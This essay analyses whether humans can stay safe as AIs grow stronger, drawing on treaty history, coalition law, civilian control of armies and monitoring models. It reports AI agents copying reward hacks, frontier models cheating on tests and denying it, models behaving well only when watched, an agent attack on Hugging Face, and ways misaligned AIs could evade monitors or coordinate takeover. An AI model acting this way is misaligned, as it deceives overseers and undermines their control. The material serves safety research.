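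Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 of the agreements, dating from 1784 to 1911, and placed them on a scale of harshness. The terms began to get harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was growing more powerful and the Native nations weaker. The 1871 reform took the power to negotiate treaties away from the president and gave the House of Representatives more say, but it made little difference to the terms.

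The bargains therefore got worse well before battles outnumbered treaties. This fits Fearon's point that a declining side has to fear peace as well as war. Someone who only counted treaties in the 1820s and 1830s would have thought relations were going well. A long run of peaceful agreements between people and an AI could be just as misleading if each gave people a little less.

Even the peaceful exchanges often involved force. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the government used its military superiority to pay less for Native land. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating "raid" and "trade" as the only choices. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use to lower the price they will have to pay. This violence can include threats, as well as settlement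 that drives away game and spreads disease. The Native nation decides how strongly to resist, the settlers then offer a price, and war follows if the nation refuses it. An AI might similarly lower the price of a town by buying up the energy it depends on before making an offer.

### Did the shift in power cause the wars?

Anderson and McChesney argue, according to The American Conservative, that each side was more likely to fight when fighting became easier, for example because of better weapons, and more likely to negotiate when it was clear who owned the land. They emphasize the standing army that the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted to take land by force generally had to do the fighting themselves or call out a local militia, which gave them good reason to settle disputes peacefully. Afterward they could ask Washington to send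 troops, and officers could win promotion in battle.

This explanation concerns who paid for the fighting as well as who was stronger. It accounts well for the rise in battles after 1840, but a change in the 1840s can't explain why treaty terms had worsened 20 years earlier. Relative power seems to explain the terms better, and the army helps explain why the United States stopped offering terms at all.

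Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest other reasons why fighting increased as settlement moved west. In their model, war is more likely when a nation is closely attached to its land and depends little on trade with settlers, because it won't accept any price the settlers would pay. These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from the counts of treaties and battles how much each contributed.

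The commitment problem fits only part of this history. The United States repeatedly reopened bargains as it grew stronger. It promised the Black Hills to the Lakota in 1868, then forced them to surrender the land in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there. But the theory also predicts that a declining side will fight early, while it can still win. Native alliances sometimes did, and one destroyed an American army in Ohio in 1791. Most of the battles came much later, when the Native nations had little chance of winning. Perhaps they could not foresee how many settlers would come, and they were separate nations that found it hard to act together. Both difficulties could also keep people from acting in time against an AI.

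The theory also has trouble explaining why some rising powers go to war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state should keep the peace because it will be stronger later. Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, and they still went to war. An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to behave well for now, so its good behavior is weak evidence about its later plans. But people can't count on it to wait until it is stronger.

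People have one great advantage over the Native nations. They create the AI and decide whether to train the next version, while the Native nations had not created the United States and could not stop more settlers from arriving. In other ways the comparison may be too hopeful, because both sides in American history were human and some Americans objected to what their government was doing. The shift in power also took generations, which gave both sides time to see it coming.

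### How fast the gap is moving

AI capabilities are growing much faster than nineteenth-century America did. METR measures them by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best models' time horizon on METR's tasks, which were mostly software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. By March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour.

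If time horizons doubled every seven months, a government that took 18 months to negotiate an agreement would end up dealing with AIs whose time horizons were about six times as long as when it started. If they doubled twice as fast, they would be about 35 times as long. The AIs wouldn't necessarily be six or 35 times as powerful, because time horizons measure capability at a certain kind of work and are weak evidence of whether an AI could win a conflict or repair its own power stations. People's chance of winning might barely change for years and then drop quickly once robots could do the remaining physical work. METR's figures therefore don't show where people are in the two-year example, but they suggest that the next round of bargaining will come soon.

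Developers could choose to slow down. If time horizons would otherwise double every seven months, and every developer stopped all progress for six weeks, time horizons on any date after the pause would be about 13 percent shorter than without it. If they would otherwise double every three and a half months, the same pause would make them about a quarter shorter.

A pause by a single company would gain much less time, because its rivals could carry on. It might still be worthwhile if the company used it to improve security, since better security could protect its models long after the pause ended.

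Extra time alone doesn't solve a commitment problem. If the two-year example began with an extra year in which people's chance of winning stayed at 0.9, people would do best to wait through that year and then fight just before their chance fell. The extra year would prevent the war only if people used it to slow the later fall or to find a way to make the AI's promises binding.

A longer delay by all the leading developers would give people much more time. Each company would have to trust its rivals not to continue in secret, and not to abandon the agreement if they gained a lead. Governments could inspect data centers and punish companies that cheated, but rival governments would have the same doubts about one another. People would therefore have to solve a commitment problem among themselves before they had enough time to work on the one between humans and AI.

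## Law upheld by a coalition: can the strong protect the weak?

A promise is more reliable if a third party will punish whoever breaks it. On the coalition reading of the stable power asymmetry assumption, that third party could be an *enforcing coalition*, made up mostly of other AIs, that acts together against anyone who breaks the rules. If such a coalition held together, people could be safe even among much stronger AIs that didn't care about them.

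### Robots as neighbors

When Robin Hanson asked some undergraduates what robots they would want in the future, most wanted feeble, stupid ones that would be easy to kill. Hanson compared this to moving to a country because its people were sickly. A sensible emigrant looks for useful trading partners and little theft, and cares little about what values the locals report in surveys. A retired emigrant has no skills to sell and cares mainly that her savings are safe.

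Hanson expects people to be in the retired emigrant's position once AIs are vastly more capable than humans. People should therefore want AIs that respect property and live under the same law as they do. People could do well even if their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people own 90 percent of an economy worth 100. If AIs make it 1,000 times as large and the human share falls to 1 percent, people will own 1,000 instead of 90.

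In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), Hanson argues that trade, contracts and treaties already let people live peacefully with strangers whose values they don't share. The strangers only have to understand the terms and know what behavior to expect. Hanson wants people and AIs to live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and the same institutions to keep the peace among AIs and between AIs and people.

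Shared institutions could give AIs a reason not to cheat people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that courts strictly enforce the retirement and bequest contracts that older generations use to save for old age and to pay younger ones to stay loyal. If such contracts became deeply entrenched, breaking them would cast doubt on other contracts too. For example, an AI that had sold chips to another AI on credit might worry about being paid if a court let someone off paying a human's pension.

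A commenter on Hanson's post describes how AIs could ruin humans without breaking any contract. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the air. They might subsidize oxygen for everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to pay the market price. Rapid inflation could also wipe out humans' savings. Neither measure would explicitly target humans, so applying the same law to everyone is not enough. Humans also need some protection against general rules that harm only them.

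### What keeps the strong on the side of the law

In this argument, law means a standing promise by those who hold most of the power in a society to side against any aggressor, whoever the victim is. A statute that let everyone rob one nationality would break the promise, even if a parliament passed it. Without such a promise, the strongest alliance of the moment takes what it likes, and everyone suffers from constant conflict.

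Suppose ten AIs have a strength of 10 each and humanity has a strength of 1. An AI that attacks people while the others keep the promise faces a combined strength of 91. Five AIs attacking together would still lose, 50 to 51, so a successful attack needs six. People contribute almost nothing to their own defense, but they are safe unless six AIs join forces against them.

Two things could prevent that even if the AIs aren't kind. One is the risk of exposure. Plotters have to approach possible allies, who may report them and have good reason to if the law also punishes those who keep quiet. If each agent they approach has a 2 percent chance of reporting them, a plot that needs five recruits has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret, but one that needs 200 has less than a 2 percent chance.

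People would therefore be safer among thousands of powerful AIs than among ten, even though humanity's share of the total power would be smaller. But counting agents overstates the protection if many are copies of one model, because an argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all. About 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so large numbers do not necessarily stop AIs from organizing.

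Looters also risk being robbed next. Once a majority has robbed one minority, everyone expects a second robbery to be easier to arrange, with some of the first looters among its victims. In the table's invented example, nine AIs could seize everything people own and divide it equally, but each AI would then run some risk that the others later take everything it has. The last column shows how high that risk must be for looting to leave an AI worse off on average.

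| People own | Each AI owns | Each AI's gain from looting | Risk of being next that deters looting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **81** | 1 | 9 | More than 90% |
| **9** | 9 | 1 | More than 10% |
| **0.9** | 9 | 0.1 | More than about 1% |

Hanson's pensioners are in the bottom row, where even a slight fear among the AIs of being next protects the pensioners. But people now own nearly everything, which puts them in the top row, where almost nothing would deter the AIs. People might be in most danger early on, before the AIs had much of their own to lose.

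### Where the law might stop

Looters have less to fear if everyone can see where the looting will end. The line between humans and AIs is an obvious stopping point. Game theorists call this a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out. If AIs rob humans, each AI may reasonably expect the robbery to stop at that line. In the middle row of the table, the AIs would rob humans if they put the risk of being robbed next at 2 percent, but they would not rob another AI for the same gain if they thought that would raise the risk to 20 percent.

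A clear line also makes plotting safer. If every AI can guess which side the others will take, plotters have less need to risk asking one another.

People could try to make the division between humans and AIs less sharp. It would help to have many different kinds of AI, people who are partly machine, and friendships and businesses that include both humans and AIs. Separate legal systems for people and AIs would be dangerous.

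This advice conflicts with most forms of containment, which treat AIs differently because they are AIs. Current law makes them property, and if a rule required an off switch in every AI, they would all know which group they belonged to. Even Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights withholds some rights that people have. A government could perhaps base its rules on what an agent can do, so that they also covered some companies and modified humans. But people may have to choose between controlling AIs now and living under the same law as them later.

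Human history gives only limited evidence about how well law protects a minority. Majorities seldom rob old people, but most people love somebody old and expect to be old themselves. Groups that many people dislike are a better test, and governments have often used the law to take their property. Those groups might have fared worse without law, but that is only modest reassurance for people who will depend on the law completely.

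Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs would probably keep law among themselves and leave people out. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that he might rob his neighbors. One AI could likewise take human property without alarming other AIs. In their view, the AIs would much prefer taking the property to pretending that slow, stupid primates owned most of the Earth.

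The comparison with hens shows that a looter may have little to fear from precedent, but humans, unlike hens, can sell property to those who might later loot them. If an AI buys land from a person, its title depends on that person having owned the land. An AI that denied all human property rights would therefore cast doubt on much of what other AIs had bought. The AIs could avoid this problem by recognizing every sale made before a certain date, so the old claims would delay a seizure of human property more than they would prevent it.

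Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would need the deterrents that hold a human coalition together. AIs might inspect one another's minds for treachery, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't take part in such deals, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one. Mind inspection would make it easier to recruit reliable conspirators, though it would also help a coalition that wanted to find conspirators. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible, but not certain, that one AI would get far enough ahead to dominate all its rivals, leaving no coalition for people to join.

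### A small risk, taken very often

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a hypothetical world run by *ems*, software copies of human brains that think much faster than people. Hanson suggests that ems might not rob or kill ordinary humans if the two groups shared legal and financial systems and kept many social ties. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, the economist Bryan Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He estimates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 percent per human year.

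That figure assumes about 100 generations a year. Cutting the risk to 0.05 percent per generation would reduce the yearly risk to about 5 percent, but the risk over 20 years would still be about 63 percent. The same problem arises with any AI society that changes much faster than ours, whether or not it contains copies of human brains.

Hanson replied that the suggestion was only a "reasonable hope", and that the age of em might last just a year or two, after which little could be predicted. Caplan pointed out that this doesn't answer the calculation. A better answer is that the risk need not stay constant. If it began at 0.5 percent and halved with each generation, because respect for property became more entrenched, the total would never exceed 1 percent. Hanson's plan depends on such entrenchment. But generations of ems might also drift away from old customs, which would raise the risk.

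### Why armies obey unarmed civilians

The examples of emigrants and pensioners make the problem look easier than it is, because the people who threaten them are weaker than the state. Whoever holds the most force is harder to restrain. Laws work only while soldiers and police are loyal, so an army that obeys civilians is a better model for a superior AI that obeys the law.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They predict that the humans living there will end up in charge, though they can't say when or how. Generals in a democracy are in a somewhat similar position to those humans because they have weapons that civilians lack, yet in many countries they have taken orders from civilians for generations.

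A country wants its military to be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, but also to remain subordinate to them. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "civil–military problematique", according to *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*. People want much the same from an advanced AI.

Armies often don't obey civilian governments. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* reviews a study by Naunihal Singh, who found that 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67 percent in Latin America and 50 percent in Asia. Civilian control shows that a stronger party can obey a weaker one for a long time, but it has failed many times even among humans.

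*An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (Kohn, 1997) gives several reasons why civilian control succeeds where it does. Soldiers see the government as legitimate. Legislatures control military budgets and investigate mistakes, and courts punish individual officers. Other armed groups, such as militias and police, could resist a coup. Most importantly, officers believe they should obey. Kohn thinks their own discipline and restraint maintain civilian control from day to day, whether or not they would face prison for rebelling.

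Singh adds an explanation based on what soldiers expect one another to do. A coup is more like a *coordination game*, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing, than like a battle. A soldier may join plotters he dislikes if he thinks they will win, or stay in barracks despite liking them if he thinks they will lose. Plotters have often seized the main radio station first, because a confident broadcast can persuade the army that the coup has already succeeded.

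The same logic applies to a secure government. Kohn writes that in countries with long traditions of civilian control, soldiers know that any step toward insubordination would start a crisis they would lose. Each soldier expects the others to stay out of a coup, so nobody joins one, which confirms the expectation. This is how a weaker group can command a stronger one.

### Which of these reasons would restrain AIs

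Expectations about other agents should carry over best to AIs, because an AI needs no human feelings to avoid joining a revolt that it expects to fail. But while soldiers find it hard to learn what thousands of other soldiers privately think, copies of one AI model might learn a good deal about what the others would do by considering what they would do themselves. If so, an apparently stable order could collapse very quickly after a signal that control had changed hands.

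Having different companies' AIs guard different systems would be like having armed groups that oppose one another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, warns that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose a government could stop rebellious AIs by cutting their electricity, canceling their passwords or sending in the police. If one company's model ran the power grid, the password system and police dispatch, it could disable all three safeguards.

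Kohn recommends relying partly on citizen-soldiers, who might refuse to take part in a revolt. An army that replaced them with AIs would lose this protection, and a human general could more easily stage a coup with obedient machines. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI lets a government do more but makes it dependent on the AI agents and the companies that supply them.

Legal punishment would carry over to an AI only if it had something courts could take away. The legislature's oversight would also weaken as the AI's work became harder to follow. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* describes Feaver's theory that civilians oversee soldiers as an employer oversees an employee, and must find out whether they are "working" or "shirking". Civilians already find this difficult, and Kohn notes that they often know little about military affairs.

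One traditional answer, from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, was to give professional soldiers independence in military matters so that they would stay out of politics. But Kohn points out that civilians then control less of what the military does. According to the Ashbrook Center, Feaver found that American civilians did not rely on this method during the Cold War and habitually interfered in military matters. An AI police force with wide independence might never attempt a coup but still leave people with little say over how it enforced the law. Kolt expects that AI agents may eventually decide for themselves which laws to enforce and against whom.

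Armies also have a reason to obey because they depend on civilians for food, fuel, weapons and recruits, and most soldiers have civilian families. In the bargaining model's terms, their independence is low. An advanced AI that could supply itself would be more independent, so it might lack this reason to obey.

Kohn thinks civilian control depends most on officers' own restraint. AIs could have similar restraint if developers managed to instill it, but people would then be relying on the AIs' aims. Changes in ideology and technology also seem to have contributed at least as much as law to the decline of coups in rich democracies. Civilian control is therefore good evidence that the weaker side doesn't need to be able to win a fight, but much weaker evidence that law can replace the right values.

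### When AIs police one another

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion in the bargaining model. If law still protects people after they have lost all their leverage, either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself must enforce it. If another AI enforces it, that AI's attitude to people matters.

Mohseni also works out when a population of AIs could keep its members in line. Some variants are aligned and leave people a share of the resources. Misaligned variants leave people nothing. All of them grow in proportion to what they keep, so generosity slows growth. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with some probability and take away a fraction of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

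share left to people > chance of detection × fraction taken away.

Suppose aligned AIs leave people 10 percent of their resources and keep 90 percent. Monitors catch 40 percent of misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, so misaligned AIs keep 80 percent on average. The misaligned AIs therefore grow more slowly and gradually die out.

This changes if the monitors come from the same population. Misaligned monitors in the model catch nobody, so detection falls as misaligned variants spread. When half the population is misaligned, the chance of detection drops from 40 to 20 percent and the average loss to 0.1. Both kinds then keep 0.9 and grow equally fast. Above that point, the misaligned AIs grow faster and take over. In general, the tipping point is

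1 − share left to people / (initial chance of detection × fraction taken away).

The table keeps the share at 0.1 and the fraction taken away at 0.5.

| Initial chance of detection | Average loss at first | Misaligned share at the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 0.2 | 50% |
| **25%** | 0.125 | 20% |
| **20%** | 0.1 | 0% |

A fairly small decline in detection can therefore remove most of the safety margin. When the detection rate is 25 percent, a population recovers if 15 percent of its members are misaligned, but not if 25 percent are. When the rate is 20 percent, even one misaligned variant can start to spread. Detection might well decline this way, because more capable AIs are probably better at hiding.

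Generosity also reduces the margin. If aligned AIs left people 0.15 instead of 0.1, the tipping point in the top row would fall from 50 to 25 percent. Mohseni recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch. In the top row, detection would then stay at 40 percent, and misaligned variants would become rarer however common they were at the start. But human monitors may not be skilled enough, and AI monitors from another company might have faults of their own.

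The AIs that care about people may also leave it to one another to provide for them. In another of Mohseni's results, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has, because each would prefer that another AI did the giving. The generous AIs also grow more slowly than the rest. One AI that cares about people is therefore not enough to protect them for long in a population that contains selfish ones.

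These results depend on AIs competing roughly as species do. At present, developers choose which models to copy, and customers can abandon a model that behaves badly. Mohseni counts both as sanctions, and they could be much heavier than losing half of one's resources, since a company can delete every copy of a misaligned model.

The model differs from the case for a coalition mainly in assuming that misaligned monitors catch nobody. If selfish AIs feared being robbed next, they would report thefts from people to protect their own property, and detection would not fall as selfish AIs became more common. Whether they would do this depends on how clear the distinction is between people and AIs.

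Dishonest reports could be as harmful as silence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies systems in which AI agents can report one another for breaking rules. Good agents report the violations they see, but bad ones file false reports to get rid of competitors. Suppose 20 of 100 agents are bad. If good agents report each bad agent once, and each bad agent falsely reports a different four good ones, 80 percent of the reports will be false. An enforcer that removed every agent named in a report would remove all 100.

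### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Mohseni's variants have fixed characters, so a population gets worse only when bad variants outgrow good ones. Experiments with current AI agents suggest that a population could get worse much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents would copy one another's reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

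Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer, which the instructions explicitly forbade. In some experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled each submission as accepted or rejected.

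Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 33 percent of those in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling team members that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. The models and their instructions stayed the same after that round, but 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

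Some workers copied cheats even when detection was good. In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is encouraging because it suggests an AI can catch others of its own kind. But 34 percent of the workers who then saw the cheat copied it, though the record nearly always marked it as rejected. In another experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. This reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

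Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the system had. In a separate experiment with unlabeled submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one.

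These results support the idea that agents base their behavior on what others do and what the authorities appear to accept, as soldiers do in a coup. An enforcing coalition of AIs might therefore break down after one visible offense went unpunished, even if no one had plotted against it. It might also be quite easy to preserve if warnings reached its members in time.

The experiments are weaker evidence about whether AIs would rob or attack people. They all used programming problems with a faulty test, and agents may find it much easier to excuse cheating on a bad test than harming someone. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. The cheating did not always continue. Among agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of the others, but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took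 over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A coalition would benefit from members like this, but reporting helps only if somebody acts on it. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which agents reported cheating but had no means of stopping it. It is also hard to know in advance which models will be reliable. In a different study Vaid cites, an earlier model from the same company, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

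## Restraint that comes from the AI's own aims

A coalition of AIs holds together better if its members want it to, and armies obey civilians largely because officers think they should. Critics of containment often conclude from cases like these that once an AI is stronger than everyone who might restrain it, only its own aims can still restrain it, because nobody has to enforce them.

The bargaining model supports this. If an AI is fully independent and people cannot harm it, they have no leverage, so they stay as well off as they were before AI only if it cares about them. Mohseni also calculates how much the AI has to care.

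### How much an independent AI has to care

The AI in the model weighs its own goal against the human payoff. A weight of 0 on the human payoff makes it selfish, and a weight of 1 means that it wants only what is good for people. Suppose people need a quarter of all resources to live as they did before AI, and that this life is worth 0.632 to them, the value that Mohseni's formula gives. An AI with a capability of 10 gives up 2.5 of its own output if it leaves them that quarter. At a weight of 0.5, it counts the loss as 1.25 and the benefit to people as 0.316, so it keeps the resources. It will leave people their quarter only if its weight is greater than

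capability × share people need / (capability × share people need + value of life before AI).

With these numbers, the minimum is 2.5/3.132, or about 0.80, for any method of bargaining. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power chooses the share it likes best, so it must care somewhat more before it will choose one as large as a quarter.

| Capability | What leaving people a quarter costs the AI | Minimum weight | Weight needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
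|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| **100** | 25 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **1,000** | 250 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The weights depend on the model's units, so their trend is more informative than their exact values, and a weight of 0.98 doesn't mean the AI behaves well 98 percent of the time. An AI that can do more with its resources gives up more by leaving some to people, so it has to care more about people to do so.

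Training could also teach an AI to care about something that only resembles human welfare, such as the ratings people give it. At a capability of 100, a weight of 0.98 is just above the minimum if the AI cares about people themselves. If only half of its concern follows their actual welfare, Mohseni's formula gives an effective weight of 0.96, which is below the minimum, so people lose their quarter.

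### An AI that can have enough

The required weight approaches 1 only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to that unit's value to people who have just regained their old standard of living. For example, an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible has an insatiable goal, because it can always use another computer. If it wanted only to keep one museum open, it would gain nothing from more money once it had covered the museum's costs.

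If all the resources in the world are never worth more than 1 to the AI, the minimum weight in the example stays at 0.28 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, first with insatiable goals and then with goals limited in this way. About 42 percent of the combinations required a weight of at least 0.9 when the goals were insatiable. None required that much when the goals were limited, although about 63 percent still required the AI to care to some degree.

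Economic growth could have the same effect as a limited goal. Suppose that whenever the AI's capability rises tenfold, resources also become ten times as productive for people. At a capability of 100, people would need only a fortieth of the resources. The AI would still give up 2.5 by leaving them that much, and a weight of 0.80 would still be enough. Mohseni answers that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point. There must be some minimum, but it could be very small.

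Nobody knows whether advanced AIs will have insatiable goals. More resources help with almost any such goal, but that doesn't tell us how many AIs will have one. Today's assistants mostly finish a task and stop. Even a limited goal, though, can lead an AI to take more than it needs if the extra makes success a little more certain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, yet they carried on after finding a way to cheat.

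Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. The masters in Gauthier's story used force because they wanted the slaves' labor, and an AI whose robots do everything has no such motive. An AI with a limited goal could also satisfy people who want only to consume, since this would take few of its resources. Mohseni agrees about such people but points out that people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which could keep it from achieving its goal however little they consume.

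Suppose the ability to correct the AI is worth 0.4 to people, and the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to the AI. If people with full control would correct it half the time, the AI would lose 0.4 on average by giving them control, so it agrees only if it puts more than half its weight on the human payoff. The threshold falls to a third if they would correct it a quarter of the time, and rises to two-thirds if they always would. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that cares more about the human payoff, although the required weight does not rise with the AI's capability.

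The result assumes that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. Some people would probably accept that trade, and Barnett's argument is stronger for them. For everyone else, even an AI with limited goals needs some concern for people, but it doesn't need to be almost perfectly aligned.

### The advantage developers have during training

Instilling that concern also takes power. A government that wants loyal citizens controls some hours of schooling and perhaps the television news, and can't see what a child thinks of either. A developer, by contrast, chooses everything a model learns from and what to reward. It can test the model in millions of invented situations, restore an earlier version and start again, or alter the model's internal workings directly. No state could lawfully do this to a citizen, and few would know how to. A method that works on one copy of a model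 also works on every other copy.

Developers need to be more powerful than the AI only until the right aims are established, but instilling values still partly depends on the assumption that humans stay more powerful. Developers have to instill those aims before the AI can stop them, and they have to do so again for each new model. If AIs come to train their own successors, as their growing share of AI research suggests they may, people will also have to check whether the new model has the old one's aims.

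Controlling a model's training does not give developers control over what it learns, because they can reward only what they can measure. Anthropic published research in August 2026 on models that had learned to cheat during training. These models went on to more serious misbehavior, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

### Telling whether it worked

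Models can often recognize a test, so a model may behave well only when it is being tested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this "performative compliance".

Suppose one in ten trained models would misbehave if it thought nobody was looking. If nine-tenths of those bad models recognize the tests and behave well during them, passing lowers the chance that a model is bad only from 10 percent to about 9 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from the result.

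More tests help if the model sometimes fails to recognize one. A model that recognizes each test 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, has less than one chance in 20,000 of recognizing all of 1,000 tests. But a more cautious model would behave well whenever it was unsure, and no number of tests would expose it. It would also behave well in real use for as long as it couldn't tell real use from a test. That is a safeguard, but it is a form of containment, because the model holds back in case somebody is watching and will stop holding back once people can no longer build a convincing test.

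Some models misbehave even when they are probably being watched. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on hacking tasks with explicit rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI it used to read the records may have missed some cases.

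The Decoder reports that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while another, Claude Mythos Preview, recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both had learned the rules without acquiring much motive to keep them. AISI also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, which would make a falling cheating rate difficult to interpret.

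### AI that follows the law

Developers might do better to instill obedience to the law, a narrower aim than concern for human welfare. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should obey the law even when the people they work for order them to break it. The law would place duties on the agents directly. Such an agent would obey even if it faced no penalty, unlike Holmes's "bad man," who obeys only to avoid punishment.

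Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. A future agent could look up the relevant statutes, notice when they change and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Mohseni's minimum doesn't apply to an AI that treats theft as forbidden. The minimum assumes that the AI trades its own output against human welfare, so a large enough gain can outweigh any given amount of concern. An AI that won't steal doesn't weigh what it would gain by stealing, so its scruple need not get stronger as it becomes more capable, although it does have more to gain from finding a loophole.

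O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about AI in government. They call agents that would carry out any order "AI henchmen", and expect a government staffed by them to be much more prone to tyranny. Suing officials afterward often fails because legal immunities protect them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore consider it essential to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power. An army of law-following agents might refuse to join a coup, as citizen-soldiers sometimes do.

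But legislators wrote existing law for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful when an AI does it at superhuman speed or on a huge scale. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on the offender's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI. And an AI that obeyed every law could still outbid people for land or persuade a legislature to change the law in its favor.

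Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of the proposal is quite practical. Spanish authorities can already fine an investment fund in its own name even though it is not a legal person, and they could treat an AI with its own reserved computing budget the same way. The objection is that obedience to law may be no easier to instill than any other aim. An AI that follows only the letter of the law will look for ways around it. To follow the spirit, it has to understand what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back all the old disagreements about values.

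That last inference is hasty. People who disagree bitterly about abortion can usually agree on what a speed limit is for, and an AI only needs to understand what most laws are for to follow them sensibly. Motivation is the harder problem, as the AISI tests suggest, because a model can understand a rule and still break it.

### Aims that accept correction

An AI that follows current law will change its conduct when legislators change the law, but an AI with fixed values might not. If the rulers of 1800 had instilled their values in a machine stronger than any later government, it might still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. Today's developers have no reason to think they are the first generation to get everything right, and they may also make mistakes in training.

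Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. He argues, in a passage Mohseni quotes, that such a machine "will defer to human control actions". Someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that the machine is about to do something people don't want, so the machine has a reason to let them switch it off.

Suppose an AI's plan has a 60 percent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 40 percent chance of harming them by 10 units. If the AI goes ahead, the expected benefit is 2. If it lets people decide and they always judge correctly, they will allow the plan only if it is good, and the expected benefit is 6. An AI that cares only about what people want therefore does better by deferring to them.

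Now suppose that the AI is 99 percent sure the plan is good, and that people misjudge such plans 5 percent of the time. Going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so the AI would serve people better by ignoring their judgment. When a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, as it does here, the AI defers only if it is more likely to be wrong than people are. This brings back a form of the stable power asymmetry assumption, because people have to remain better judges than the AI even if they no longer have to be stronger.

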